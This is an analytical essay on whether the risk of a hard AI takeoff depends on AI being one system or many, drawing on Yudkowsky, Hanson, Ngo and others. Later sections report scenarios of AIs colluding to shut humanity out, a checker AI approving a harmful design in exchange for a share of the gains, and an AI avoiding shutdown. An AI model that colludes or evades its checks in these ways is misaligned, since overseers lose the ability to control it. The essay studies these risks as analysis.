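# Does a hard AI takeoff depend on whether AI is one agent or many?

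## Hard takeoff and the argument that many AIs make it unlikely

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, place the end point at systems able to control the fate of civilisation. People have argued for more than twenty years about how long a takeoff would last and whether anyone could still control its course. Some argue that a sudden, dangerous takeoff is unlikely because advanced AI will consist of many systems that depend on and restrain one another. Critics reply that every AI has parts, however unified it looks, so counting systems does little to show how likely such a takeoff is.

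Most accounts of AI takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes AI better, so each gain speeds up the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord traces the idea to a 1965 passage by I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outperformed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

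Eliezer Yudkowsky used a bond to show the difference a feedback loop makes in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Someone who spends the $10 that a bond pays each year has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, so the total grows linearly (*y = mt*). Someone who reinvests every payment in more bonds earns in proportion to what they have accumulated (*dy/dt = my*), so the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used the example to explain why he did not expect old trends to continue once the output of research fed back into the researcher, though he did not think an equation like this could describe a real self-improving AI. The loop can also end quickly. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) can optimise itself once and run perhaps 50%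 faster, but optimising itself again brings no further improvement.

In 2008 Yudkowsky reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. Ord uses it much more loosely, to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work, where an AI builds an entirely new system, or where the gains soon run out. The looser sense fits current practice better. It also matters for the question of one or many, because such a loop can run through a whole industry of AI systems even if none of them changes its own code. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that, as of August 2026, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Yet Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were already announcing the arrival of the singularity, the point at which machines begin to speed up their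 own development.

### Speed, locality and abruptness

The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines a hard takeoff as one in which an AI's capability rises quickly, abruptly and locally, which are three separate properties.

Yudkowsky expected the rise to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* explains, calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is therefore hard by the wiki's definition, which extends to months, but only moderate by Bostrom's. The distinction matters because it concerns whether society has time to respond, so here a hard takeoff means one that lasts hours to months and a soft takeoff means one that lasts years or decades, which leaves some durations in between unclassified. In 2003 the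 AI researcher Ben Goertzel forecast a "semi-hard takeoff" and admitted that it wasn't very reassuring. Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers his remark in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

A takeoff is local when one project pulls far ahead of everyone else, and global when many advance together. Hanson framed the distinction as a question about makers of lawnmowers or cell phones, asking how much better the best firm's product will be than the second best or the average. Some writers use "hard" to mean local. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, calls a takeoff hard when a single computer or set of computers becomes superintelligent on its own, and soft when AI transforms society as a whole. He grants that this is a matter of degree, and suspects it is more useful to ask whether a handful of developers will control the outcome or whether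 governments and the wider public will have a large say.

The abruptness of a takeoff concerns how much warning people get. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* took the phrase to mean "foom without warning", "foom" being Yudkowsky's word for an explosive local rise. The commenter pointed out that if the explosion has to wait until an AI can rewrite an AI textbook, people might get years or decades of notice. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction raises the opposite worry, that there might be little warning. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 more neutrons, the reaction dies away. At 1.0006 it grows, and in the wrong conditions the output can double in a tenth of a second. Someone watching the number rise gradually would see nothing remarkable about the step from 0.9994 to 1.0006.

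Forecasts mix these properties in different ways. Hibbard, a computer scientist, expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and a sharp rise in intelligence, which would be a soft takeoff that speeds up at the end. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that both men thought an economy containing machine intelligences would grow very quickly compared with today's. They disagreed about whether the growth would happen in one AI or across the whole economy. A takeoff could also be slow and local. Tomasik imagines a single country leading AI development, perhaps after nationalising the research, and its government might hold that lead for years.

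The argument that there will be many AIs seems to be about whether a takeoff would be local, so it doesn't necessarily count against a fast or abrupt one.

### What the risk is

Takeoff risk here means the risk that AI changes the world faster than people can notice a mistake, agree on what to do and repair the damage. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises this concern because institutions that rely on long deliberation and slow trial and error would have no time for either.

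The mismatch can arise without a single AI or developer causing it. Ord lists several ways in which recursive self-improvement could be dangerous, and they differ in how much they depend on there being one leader. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research and society's understanding. Bigger jumps between successive models could also remove the chance to learn from the harms of intermediate models. Both could happen even with fifty equally advanced developers. Two of his other dangers do depend on a single AI or a single leader. One misaligned AI could corrupt all its successors, or a lead of a few months could widen until the winner takes everything.

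Tomasik thinks a soft takeoff is more likely, but he still expects a time when humans can't keep up with the pace of AI thinking. He sees an early case in algorithmic stock trading, where the risk is spread over many systems and owners. A soft takeoff does give people time to act before that point. Goertzel had in mind government regulation and careful peer review, and Hibbard was confident that the public and the government would react if they had time.

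### The community argument

The argument that many AIs make all this unlikely can now be put in order. It has four premises.

1. Advanced AI will be a community of interacting systems, not a single system.
2. No member can far outrun the others, because it needs what they make and because its own advances spread to them.
3. The community as a whole improves slowly enough for people to adapt.
4. Members with different aims check one another.

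Therefore the risk from takeoff is minimal.

The first two premises are intuitively appealing. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* discusses a version by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, who compares a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees. Neither tribe rules the Earth, but humans, unlike chimpanzees, can accumulate knowledge across millions of cooperating individuals, and a person cut off from that knowledge can do very little. If this is right, an AI as clever as one human is no great threat. It would have to match a civilisation, and the easiest way to do that is to work with the existing one. J. Storrs Hall made a related economic argument that an AI does better to trade for improvements than to make them all itself.

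If the first two premises are true, the takeoff will be global, but it could still be over within months. Premise 3, that the community improves slowly enough, rules this out. It is the premise most easily left unstated, perhaps because "a community" suggests something as slow as committees and markets. It also has to cover more than average speed, because a community that improved slowly for ten years and then changed radically in a month would have a modest average and still leave people no time to adapt.

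Premise 4, about mutual checks, is meant to catch errors that people miss. In 2004 Mark Waser, a member of the SL4 mailing list, imagined four friendly AIs, one of which adopts a change to its goals that later turns out to be catastrophic. The other three outvote it, and the change is undone. This is a fair example of redundancy, but all four AIs are on humanity's side from the start, and the one that errs is merely mistaken. We can infer little from it about a community of AIs that want different things and don't especially care about people.

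### The reply that everything has parts

Critics reply that premise 1 excludes nothing, because any AI capable enough to worry about will have modules, copies, or both. A human brain likewise has specialised regions that pass information around, and a company has departments. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* adds that when people told stories in which "the AI" took over the world, they always understood that a multitude of copies would be doing it, coordinated well enough that it was natural to speak of one agent. On this reading, "one AI" and "many AIs" can both describe the same machines.

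Waser had reached nearly the same conclusion from the other side. He thought that one AI with enough internal partitions should count as several. If redrawing a boundary inside a system can change whether it counts as one AI or many, then a forecast of many AIs can come true without making anyone safer. In a 2003 letter, Yudkowsky took this further and argued that many AIs pose the same problem for humanity as one AI with the same total abilities and aims. This can be called the equivalence argument. His view has not changed much since. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, his book with Nate Soares, "Why did you tell a story with only one AI" says that a story with several AIs would have been harder to write, and that it doesn't much matter whether one AI or a collection is carrying out a plan against human interests.

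The short reply, that brains have parts, works against anyone who argues directly from premise 1 to the conclusion. It doesn't address the other three premises, which are empirical claims about how far one developer can get ahead, how fast the whole field moves and whether AIs would restrain each other.

### Who has held it

The dispute goes back at least to SL4, where Goertzel and Hibbard were discussing hard and soft takeoffs in May 2003. That same month Yudkowsky wrote his private letter to Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist. Yudkowsky (2004) made it public a year later by pasting it into *Re: One or more AIs??*, his answer to Waser. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008. Hall's trade argument reached a wider audience in February 2009 with the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, and Yudkowsky commented two days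 later, pointing readers to his own posts. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers with posts at Google, argue in their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always been social and that the picture of a single ascending mind is almost certainly wrong.

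Very few of these people hold all four premises. Hall accepts the first two, but one of his calculations is in tension with premise 3. He estimates that if 30,000 AI researchers handed their jobs and salaries to 30,000 AIs of equal ability, the AI workforce could grow to the equivalent of about 5 billion humans in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. Hall calls this an upper bound and expects bottlenecks to slow things down, and ten years is long enough to count as a soft takeoff. Yet in *Engineering Utopia*, which contains the same calculation and which Sotala quotes, Hall calls real-time human oversight of AI communities "infeasible" and says that a cultural revolution could sweep through one in minutes.

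In Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view, many AIs go through a collective foom, with a much shorter doubling time than the modern economy's. Drexler expects AI services to speed up the development of further AI services, and devotes a chapter to the "ample risks" of his model. Hibbard comes closest to accepting premise 3, and he thought unregulated AI was almost certain to be unsafe.

In the *Science* essay, Evans and colleagues firmly accept premise 1, writing that "the intelligence explosion is already here". They expect intelligence to become radically more powerful, through billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, though they don't say how quickly. They also write that "power must check power", and call for someone to start building institutions in which AIs audit other AIs. Agüera y Arcas also doesn't seem to think that people are adapting comfortably. In August 2026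 Axios reported his warning that political, economic and legal institutions "weren't built to absorb AI" at its present pace.

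## When AI systems count as one and when as many

According to Premise 1 of the community argument, advanced AI will be a community and not a single system, but the premise doesn't specify what counts as a separate member. One could count sets of trained weights, running copies, training objectives, aims, memories or owners. These counts differ even for AI products that people use every day, and only some of the counts are relevant to how a takeoff would go.

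### Six things to count

The simplest way to count AI systems is by their trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Counted this way, everyone talking to the same version of a chatbot is talking to one AI. This is useful for some purposes, because a flaw in the weights is present in every copy. But it leaves out what the copies are doing, and two copies of one model can bargain against each other, one for the buyer of a house and one for the seller.

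Counting instances, or running copies, gives far larger numbers. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that even a developer who trained a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned. An AGI is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The number of instances can also change during a task. Evans and colleagues describe agents that fork in two, give subtasks to fresh copies and then recombine the results. Such an AI might be one instance at nine o'clock, four hundred at ten and one again by noon, all while working on the same job for the same person.

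Two parts of a system share a training objective when training adjusts both to improve the same measure of success. If a developer trains a whole network on whether its final answer is right, all its modules share that objective. But a developer can also use opposed objectives to build a single product. In a generative adversarial network, one network learns to produce fake images and another learns to spot them, so each does well at the other's expense.

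An AI's aims are what it tries to bring about once it is running. They can differ from its training objective, just as people may not want children even though evolution selected for leaving descendants. A commenter on *AGIs as collectives* suggested treating AIs as separate when they have different terminal goals (goals they pursue for their own sake), so that game theory describes how they deal with each other. If program A models program B and then randomises its own moves so that B can't predict them, the two are at least partly opponents. Premise 4 depends on AIs being separate in this sense, because AIs that all want the same thing can correct one another's mistakes but have no reason to resist one another's plans. Aims are also the hardest thing on the list to count. Researchers can't reliably identify them from a model's weights, and an instance may get its aim from a user's instructions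 and keep it for only a few hours.

Separate memories with narrow channels between them are another sign that AI systems are many rather than one. Two instances usually communicate in text, which a language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), whereas the model's internal state at each layer consists of thousands of numbers. Ngo thought this bottleneck might make a group of AIs easier to understand than a single AI whose modules have developed specialised ways of communicating, but he added that developers could let the members exchange data as fast as they liked. The commenter pointed out that a tight limit pushes AIs to send only what matters most but also encourages compression, and a perfectly compressed message looks like noise to anyone who can't decompress it.

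A channel between AIs can also be narrow because they withhold information, even if the physical connection is fast. *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems* describes two hypothetical subsystems that exchange weather forecasts and museum recommendations but won't share safety-critical information.

Finally, one can count owners, the people or organisations with the power to direct a system and switch it off. This count doesn't depend on how the machines work. If two rival firms merged, their two AIs would then have one owner, even if their code stayed the same. Ownership still matters in practice because separate owners have separate budgets, legal liabilities and secrets.

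### Cutting the cables

The commenter on *AGIs as collectives* also proposed a more physical test, which is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers so that no information can pass between them. If both sides still optimise, each steering towards some result, there were already two AIs before the cut. The test gives the expected answer in easy cases. A neural network cut between its tenth and eleventh layers counts as one AI because neither half pursues anything, while two banks' trading systems count as two because both keep trading after the link between them is cut.

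Surgeons have come close to running this test on people. To treat severe epilepsy, they have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In laboratory experiments, each half of such a patient's brain could respond to things the other half hadn't seen, though in daily life most patients behaved like one person. Few would conclude that everyone with an intact brain is two people. The test finds parts that *could* act alone, but such parts may still act as one while they remain connected. A thousand AI instances carrying out a single plan would easily pass the test, even though they were acting as one.

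The result also depends on which links are cut. Rival traders may all use agents that run on one developer's servers. If someone cuts the links between the agents, each keeps trading, but cutting the links to the servers stops them all.

The commenter didn't claim that these tests would settle every case, and doubted that the line between one AI and many marks a real division in the world. The category of planets is similar, in that some objects clearly belong, some clearly don't, and astronomers have to decide about some icy bodies. The comment's example from AI was iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training method. A person works with several AI assistants, a developer trains a network to imitate the whole team, and copies of that network become the assistants in the next round. The end product is a single network, but if every imitation were perfect, it would behave like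 a hierarchy of people consulting one another. With ten assistants per person, six rounds would give a hierarchy of 1,111,111 people (1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶).

### How closely two AIs are related

Instead of a yes or no, the comment offered a scale of relatedness. It assumes AIs that each consist of a neural network and a block of memory. At every step the network takes in the memory and some new observations, and puts out an action and an updated memory. Because anyone with access can copy such an AI at any moment, its history branches like a family tree. From closest to most distant, two AIs might have:

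1. the same network and the same memory, bit for bit
2. the same network, with one AI simply a later state of the other
3. the same network, and memories that branched from a common past
4. the same network, but no memories in common
5. different networks, one of which came from the other by further training
6. different networks that both came from a third by further training
7. the same architecture and training environment, but different random starting weights
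8. the same architecture, but different training
9. different architectures

Two chats with the same chatbot are at step 4, or at step 3 if both started from the same hidden instructions. A general model and a version its developer has specialised for legal work are at step 5. A developer that fills a data centre with copies of its best model has built a population at steps 3 and 4, although a phrase like "a community of AIs" suggests something around steps 8 and 9.

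The scale measures ancestry, which is a poor guide to aims. Copies at step 4 can work for opposite sides in a lawsuit, and AIs as different as those at step 9 can share a client. The scale also misses the ancestry created when developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, as they often do. If the two models have different architectures, the scale puts them at step 9 even though one learned from the other.

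### Five hard cases

The table applies the six counts and the cable test to five cases.

| Case | Weights | Instances | Training objective | Aims | Memory | Owners | Cables cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model debating within its own reasoning | one | one | one | one | one | one | one |
| A thousand instances under one coordinating instance | one | many | one | mostly one | many | one | many |
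| A firm using several developers' models | many | many | many | mostly one | many | unclear | many |
| An open market of agents | varies | many | varies | many | many | many | many |
| A human brain | one | one | unclear | mostly one | one | one | many |

Only the model debating with itself gets the same answer in every column, though its transcript can read the most like a meeting. The thousand instances count as one AI by weights or owner, but as a thousand by memory. Whether the firm's AIs have one owner or many depends on what owning an AI means, since the developers control the weights while the firm assigns the work. Every trader in an open market might be renting the same model, even though such a market looks like the clearest example of many AIs.

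So a forecast that AI will be "many" is of little use until the forecaster says which column it refers to. The combination of columns also matters. In a market with a thousand owners, a thousand aims and one set of weights, many AI systems might object to a bad plan, but a single update from the developer could change all of them.

### Modules, services and collectives

Ngo instead distinguished three kinds of AI system by how their parts came to work together. In a single AGI, a developer trains the modules together from end to end. Drexler's AI services are interlinked systems that each do particular tasks. In what Ngo called a collective AGI, many generally intelligent AIs work together much as people do.

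Vinding compared humans with chimpanzees to argue that a single clever AI is no great threat. Ngo considers what the same history meant for chimpanzees. No individual human could have taken over the world through intelligence alone, but millions of humans accumulating culture could, so the limits of each individual did not protect chimpanzees.

He lists four features that set a collective AGI apart. First, training shapes each member's own behaviour, whereas modules are trained centrally on one objective. Members cooperate because it suits each of them. Second, members are fairly similar and may start out as exact copies, while modules and services have each learned a different job. Third, every member is generally intelligent, so it can switch roles. Fourth, each member may have its own goals, however large in scale. This last feature matters most for premise 4. A translation service, by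 contrast, has no plans for the world that another service might want to block or join.

A developer can move a system from one of these types towards another. Copying a model a thousand times gives something like a collective. If the developer then trains all the copies together and rewards only the team's total result, the copies begin to resemble the modules of a single AGI.

*AGIs as collectives* then compares a collective AGI with a single AGI that can do as much high-level intellectual work. Besides interpretability, Ngo considers flexibility, retraining and agency. A collective can redesign its own norms and procedures, while the modules of a single AGI fit together more rigidly and therefore more efficiently. Ngo thought that doubling the size of a person's brain would add far more intelligence than giving that person a colleague, but that people find it much easier to improve how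 they coordinate than to improve their brains. The commenter who proposed the cable test replied that many of the reasons brains are hard to modify don't apply to AIs.

Giving new goals to a collective could be harder than giving them to a single AGI, because it is difficult to tell which member deserves credit for a joint result. A member that starts to learn a new skill may get in the others' way. The reward then falls, and that member gives up the skill.

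On agency, Ngo expected a collective to be less single-minded, since its members may have different goals. But he also thought competition between members could make the whole group behave more dangerously, as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. He concluded that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the individual members, and that for a given kind of training it isn't clear whether one AGI or a collective is preferable.

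When another commenter asked what he meant by "safer", Ngo explained that extreme agency is an important part of the main argument for AI risk, so reducing it should reduce the risk, all else equal. The commenter disagreed, arguing that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe and that the few feasible, safe designs may well be agentic. Ngo replied that most of the arguments behind this view had received too little scrutiny to deserve much confidence. Even if Ngo is right about agency, a collective would be only somewhat safer than a single AGI of equal ability, while the community argument depends on the risk being minimal.

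### Plurality as a matter of degree

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon offered a way to treat plurality as a quantity in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them, but both matter. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start uneven, the cubicles in each room soon even out, while the rooms take far longer to converge. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long period it affects its neighbours only through its average temperature.

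Suppose a building has two rooms with *n* cubicles each. Heat flows between any two cubicles in the same room with strength *a*, and between cubicles in different rooms with strength *b*. Temperature differences within a room shrink at the rate *n*(*a* + *b*), and the difference between the two rooms' averages shrinks at the rate 2*nb*. The ratio of the two rates is (*a* + *b*)/(2*b*). When *a* = *b*, the ratio is 1 and the wall between the rooms has no effect. When *a* is a hundred times *b*, the ratio is about 50. The ratio rises smoothly as *a* grows relative to *b*, with no threshold at which one building becomes two.

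Simon also had a reason to expect complex systems to look like this. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts each. One has to start again whenever he is interrupted. The other builds stable units of about ten parts, so he loses only the unit he is working on and finishes far more watches. If complex things generally arise from stable smaller ones, nearly every advanced AI will be "many" to some degree, which supports the critics' complaint that premise 1 excludes nothing.

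For AI systems, the ratio depends on the timescale. Two instances of a model may exchange a few pages of text in an hour while each does a great deal of processing internally, so over that hour they are almost separate. Over a year they may be closely connected, because the developer keeps replacing both with the same new version. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, so only interactions that can happen within that time matter.

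Simon's measure also covers only interaction, and AIs can behave alike without interacting. Two copies of a model that cannot communicate will tend to do similar things when given the same problem. They are completely separate by Simon's measure, but an engineer would gain little by asking one copy for a second opinion on the other's work.

### Voices inside one model

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that there is a kind of society even in a model debating with itself, which looked like the easy case. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The paper argues that reasoning models outperform ordinary ones partly because their traces work like a conversation between people with different personalities and expertise.

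The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models, including a close relative of each reasoning model. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check every trace for questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace, they found that DeepSeek-R1's traces were 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary relative's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain shifts of perspective. For QwQ-32B the gaps were 45.9 and 37.8 points.

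The judge also estimated how many voices each trace contained. It found five in one chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker, and seven in an attempt to rewrite a single sentence. To test these estimates, the team gave the judge 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates closely followed the true number of speakers (a rank correlation of 0.86), and it assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. The judge can evidently count the speakers in a real conversation, but this doesn't establish that several thinkers produced a reasoning trace, since it would also count seven voices in good dialogue that one novelist wrote for seven characters.

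To test for a causal effect, Kim and colleagues used a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, to select one feature that is active when a speaker expresses surprise or realisation, as with "Oh!". They then strengthened or suppressed that feature while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. (For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Over 1,024 problems, strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

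The rise is large and the fall is small, which suggests the model's existing ability didn't depend much on this feature. Strengthening the feature also made the model verify its results and backtrack more often, habits that help a lone thinker as much as a group. But in the team's statistical model, the increase in these habits accounted for only a little over a fifth of the effect (0.066 out of 0.294). Other randomly chosen conversational features also helped, by about 4 points more than random features with no link to conversation.

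The team's training experiments support the same conclusion. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, on Countdown for 250 steps, rewarding it for correct answers and, to a lesser extent, for the correct format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questioning and conflict between perspectives also became more common, although the training did not reward them directly. In another experiment, some models first learned from dialogues and others from monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers. After 40 steps of later training, the dialogue group had reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue group 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the dialogue group was at 40% at step 150 and the monologue group at about 18%. These are small models on simple tasks, but the comparison is good evidence that a conversational format helps such models learn to reason.

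In their *Science* essay, Evans and colleagues treat this as evidence that intelligence is plural at every level. They ask what happens inside a seemingly single reasoning model and answer, "A community conversation, as it turns out." Two of the essay's three authors also worked on the study, but Kim and colleagues are more careful in the study itself. They take no position on whether a trace is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discussion, and they note that some theories of human thought make the distinction unclear.

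The more careful reading fits the tests better. The voices share one set of weights, one owner and one memory. Later voices can draw on the network's stored internal computations from earlier ones as well as on their words, so they can share more than text. The Countdown training rewarded the trace as a whole, so no voice could gain at another's expense. The study found that the voices differed in temperament and expertise, which is useful for solving problems, but it didn't test whether any voice had a different goal from the rest.

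The result may even count slightly against the community argument. Premise 2 relies on AIs needing one another, and a model that gets some of the benefit of discussion on its own needs partners a little less.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that research on successful human teams may help in understanding and designing AI reasoning. The voices in their reasoning models' traces varied more in extraversion and neuroticism than those in ordinary models' traces, and less in conscientiousness. Research on human teams has found that variety in the first two traits tends to help, while variety in conscientiousness tends to hurt. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a blog post, recommends giving up analogies with human society. It argues that groups of AI agents resemble human society only because people have so far modelled them on it, and that optimising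 them for profit or academic citations could soon end the resemblance. That seems right for forecasts about takeoff, but it isn't a reason to avoid measuring what present models do.

### Which kinds of plurality could affect a takeoff

Having parts can't make a takeoff slower or safer, because every proposed AI has them. The same is true of voices in a reasoning trace. The number of instances does affect speed, because more copies working on a project can do more research, whether people call them one AI or a million.

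Separate owners could affect whether a takeoff is local. If fifty firms own comparable AIs and one makes a breakthrough, the other forty-nine have the computers and staff to copy it or respond to it. Separate aims could affect whether people stay in control, since an AI with different aims may have a reason to expose or obstruct another's plan, though it may also have a reason to make a deal.

Narrow channels between AIs could weaken one premise of the community argument while supporting another. Premise 2 requires wide channels, so that advances spread quickly from one AI to the rest, but premise 4 requires AIs that others can't easily recruit or corrupt, which is easier with narrow channels. The two premises are compatible if skills spread between AIs but aims don't. However, the same weights encode a model's skills and its dispositions, so a developer who spreads an advance by copying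 the model also spreads its aims.

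## The argument that grouping makes no difference

The equivalence argument comes from Yudkowsky's 2003 letter to Drexler. He wrote that getting a machine to "compute morality" is equally hard whether people regard the machine as one mind or many. If he is right, there is little need to settle which way of counting AIs is correct.

### Why people count minds

The letter starts from human psychology. Human minds can't merge, so two people working on a hard problem have to talk to each other. Human goals also contain what Yudkowsky called egocentric, speaker-dependent variables. For example, two parents who each want "my child" to get the last place at a school use the same words but want different things. Because people evolved among minds like these, they distinguish sharply between a group and an individual, and they may wrongly expect AIs to be clearly one or the other.

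AIs might be able to merge by pooling their parts or adopting a common aim. Yudkowsky infers from this that if a group of AIs could solve a problem, some single system should be able to solve it too. He thinks people overlook this because they have never been able to use "one big human".

This argument is plausible as a claim about what is possible, since a single computer can run a whole committee. But a developer also needs to know which design is easier to get right. A single AI that works as well as a good committee may be possible but much harder to find.

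### The messenger calculation

Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a culture that sends urgent messages by runner. Each runner has several subsystems, such as knees, heart and stomach, and if any of them fails, the message doesn't arrive. The culture learns never to rely on one runner. But some unusual runners can merge, so that two become one runner with two of everything. The merged runner stops only if both copies of the same subsystem fail.

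If a runner has *k* subsystems and each fails with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. At least one of *n* separate runners succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*. A merged pair succeeds with probability (1 − *p*²)^*k*.

| Chance that the message arrives | 3 subsystems, each failing 10% of the time | 100 subsystems, each failing 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
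| One runner | 72.9% | 0.6% |
| Two separate runners | 92.7% | 1.2% |
| A merged pair | 97.0% | 78% |
| Twelve separate runners | over 99.99% | 7% |

The merged pair is more reliable than two separate runners in both columns, but it can be less reliable than a dozen. With three subsystems, even three separate runners do better than the merged pair, at 98.0%. With a hundred, it takes 254 separate runners to match it. Yudkowsky wrote that the merged pair is probably much more reliable than a dozen separate runners and "cannot possibly be worse", because any failures that stop it would also stop two single runners. They would, but the other ten runners might still get through.

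He added that four merged runners may be more reliable than a thousand separate ones. When runners have a hundred subsystems, the merged four fail about once in 1,600 attempts and the thousand separate ones about once in 380. The merged four are not more reliable when runners have only three subsystems. The claim is strongest for complicated machines whose parts often fail, which may well describe AI.

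All these figures assume that failures are independent. If every runner drinks from the same well, and the well is bad 5% of the time, no grouping can raise the success rate above 95%. The figures also assume that merging adds no new part that can fail. In the three-subsystem case, if the connection between the merged runners fails more than about 4.5% of the time, sending them separately would be better.

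### Waser's case for several AIs

Waser mainly argued that good engineering often calls for redundancy and that a single point of failure is a very bad idea. He added that common sense favours checks and balances, and that history shows things go well when diverse opinions can flourish and badly when someone suppresses them. He complained that Yudkowsky was going against this consensus without giving a reason.

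Suppose each of the four friendly AIs in the vote Waser imagined misjudges a harmful change 10% of the time, independently of the others. An AI acting alone would adopt the change 10% of the time. If the change survives only when at least two of the other three also misjudge it, the risk falls to 0.28%.

The letter, which Yudkowsky posted in reply, implies that one AI could have the same redundancy inside it, with several evaluators that vote. Waser partly accepted this. He was willing to count a well-partitioned AI as several, but added that an AI whose partitions weren't good enough for that needed more partitions. Yudkowsky didn't address this last point in his message. The two men seem to agree that independent checks are useful and to disagree mostly about whether to call the result one AI or several. Waser's preference for several does have a practical advantage, because some separation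 comes automatically if four organisations build four AIs, whereas a developer who builds one AI has to create and maintain the partitions.

Voting doesn't help if the AI that goes wrong can ignore the result. *“Redundant” AI alignment*, an essay on a personal website, gives a simple model of a case where an AI can avoid shutdown only if it is more capable than every other AI. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that the most capable AI goes out of control, so adding weaker AIs doesn't change it. Adding AIs can increase the danger if more capable AIs are harder to control, because the best of many is usually more capable than the best of a few. If each AI's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance of losing control of it is a tenth of its capability, the risk of catastrophe is 5% with one AI and 8% with four.

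### Paperclips and staples

The messengers all want the same thing, so their example can teach us about honest mistakes but little about AIs with different aims. To discuss such AIs, Yudkowsky used the example of two "thermostat AIs", his term for AIs that compute what is desirable in a very simple and inhuman way. One cares only about paperclips and the other only about staples. If they are about equally strong, they may agree to divide the solar system to avoid the losses from fighting.

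Suppose there are 100 units of material and people are using 4 of them. If the two AIs split only what people aren't using, they get 48 units each. If they split everything, they get 50 each. Both prefer to split everything, so their rivalry doesn't protect people. For the people who lose their 4 units, the result is much the same as if a single AI had wanted both paperclips and staples.

People expect something better because human fairness persists even where the conditions that produced it are gone. Our ancestors often had to deal with others of similar strength, which left people with a sense of honour and reciprocity that they sometimes extend to those who can't retaliate. Yudkowsky compares this to the taste for sugar and fat, which evolved when calories were scarce and persists where they are plentiful. The thermostat AIs have no such instinct, so their deal would include only those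 whose consent they needed.

Yudkowsky then considers whether people could force their way into the deal. He asks why a threat serious enough to make both AIs treat people as equals wouldn't also work against a single AI that wanted both paperclips and staples. He concludes that people need AIs that value sentient life for its own sake, and that the problem is about the same for one AI as for a thousand.

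In 2022 he went further in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He now thought that sufficiently intelligent AIs could probably behave as a single agent, whereas in 2003 he had argued only that a group might look like one to those outside it. *AGI Ruin* holds that a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity has an obvious equilibrium in which the twenty cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. The AIs could reason about one another's code and make commitments the others could verify, while people couldn't reliably do either. So if a developer assigned one AI to check another's designs, the first might approve a harmful design in exchange for a share of the gains.

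### Merging and the rule of law

There is an economic reason why AIs might merge rather than just cooperate. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they lose opportunities because each side keeps secrets. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but face a new one, because managers and employees don't always serve the owners. Two AIs could avoid this new problem by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would need to verify it only once, while building it, and Dai thought this would be much easier than checking what code an existing AI was running. He suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a single AI this way.

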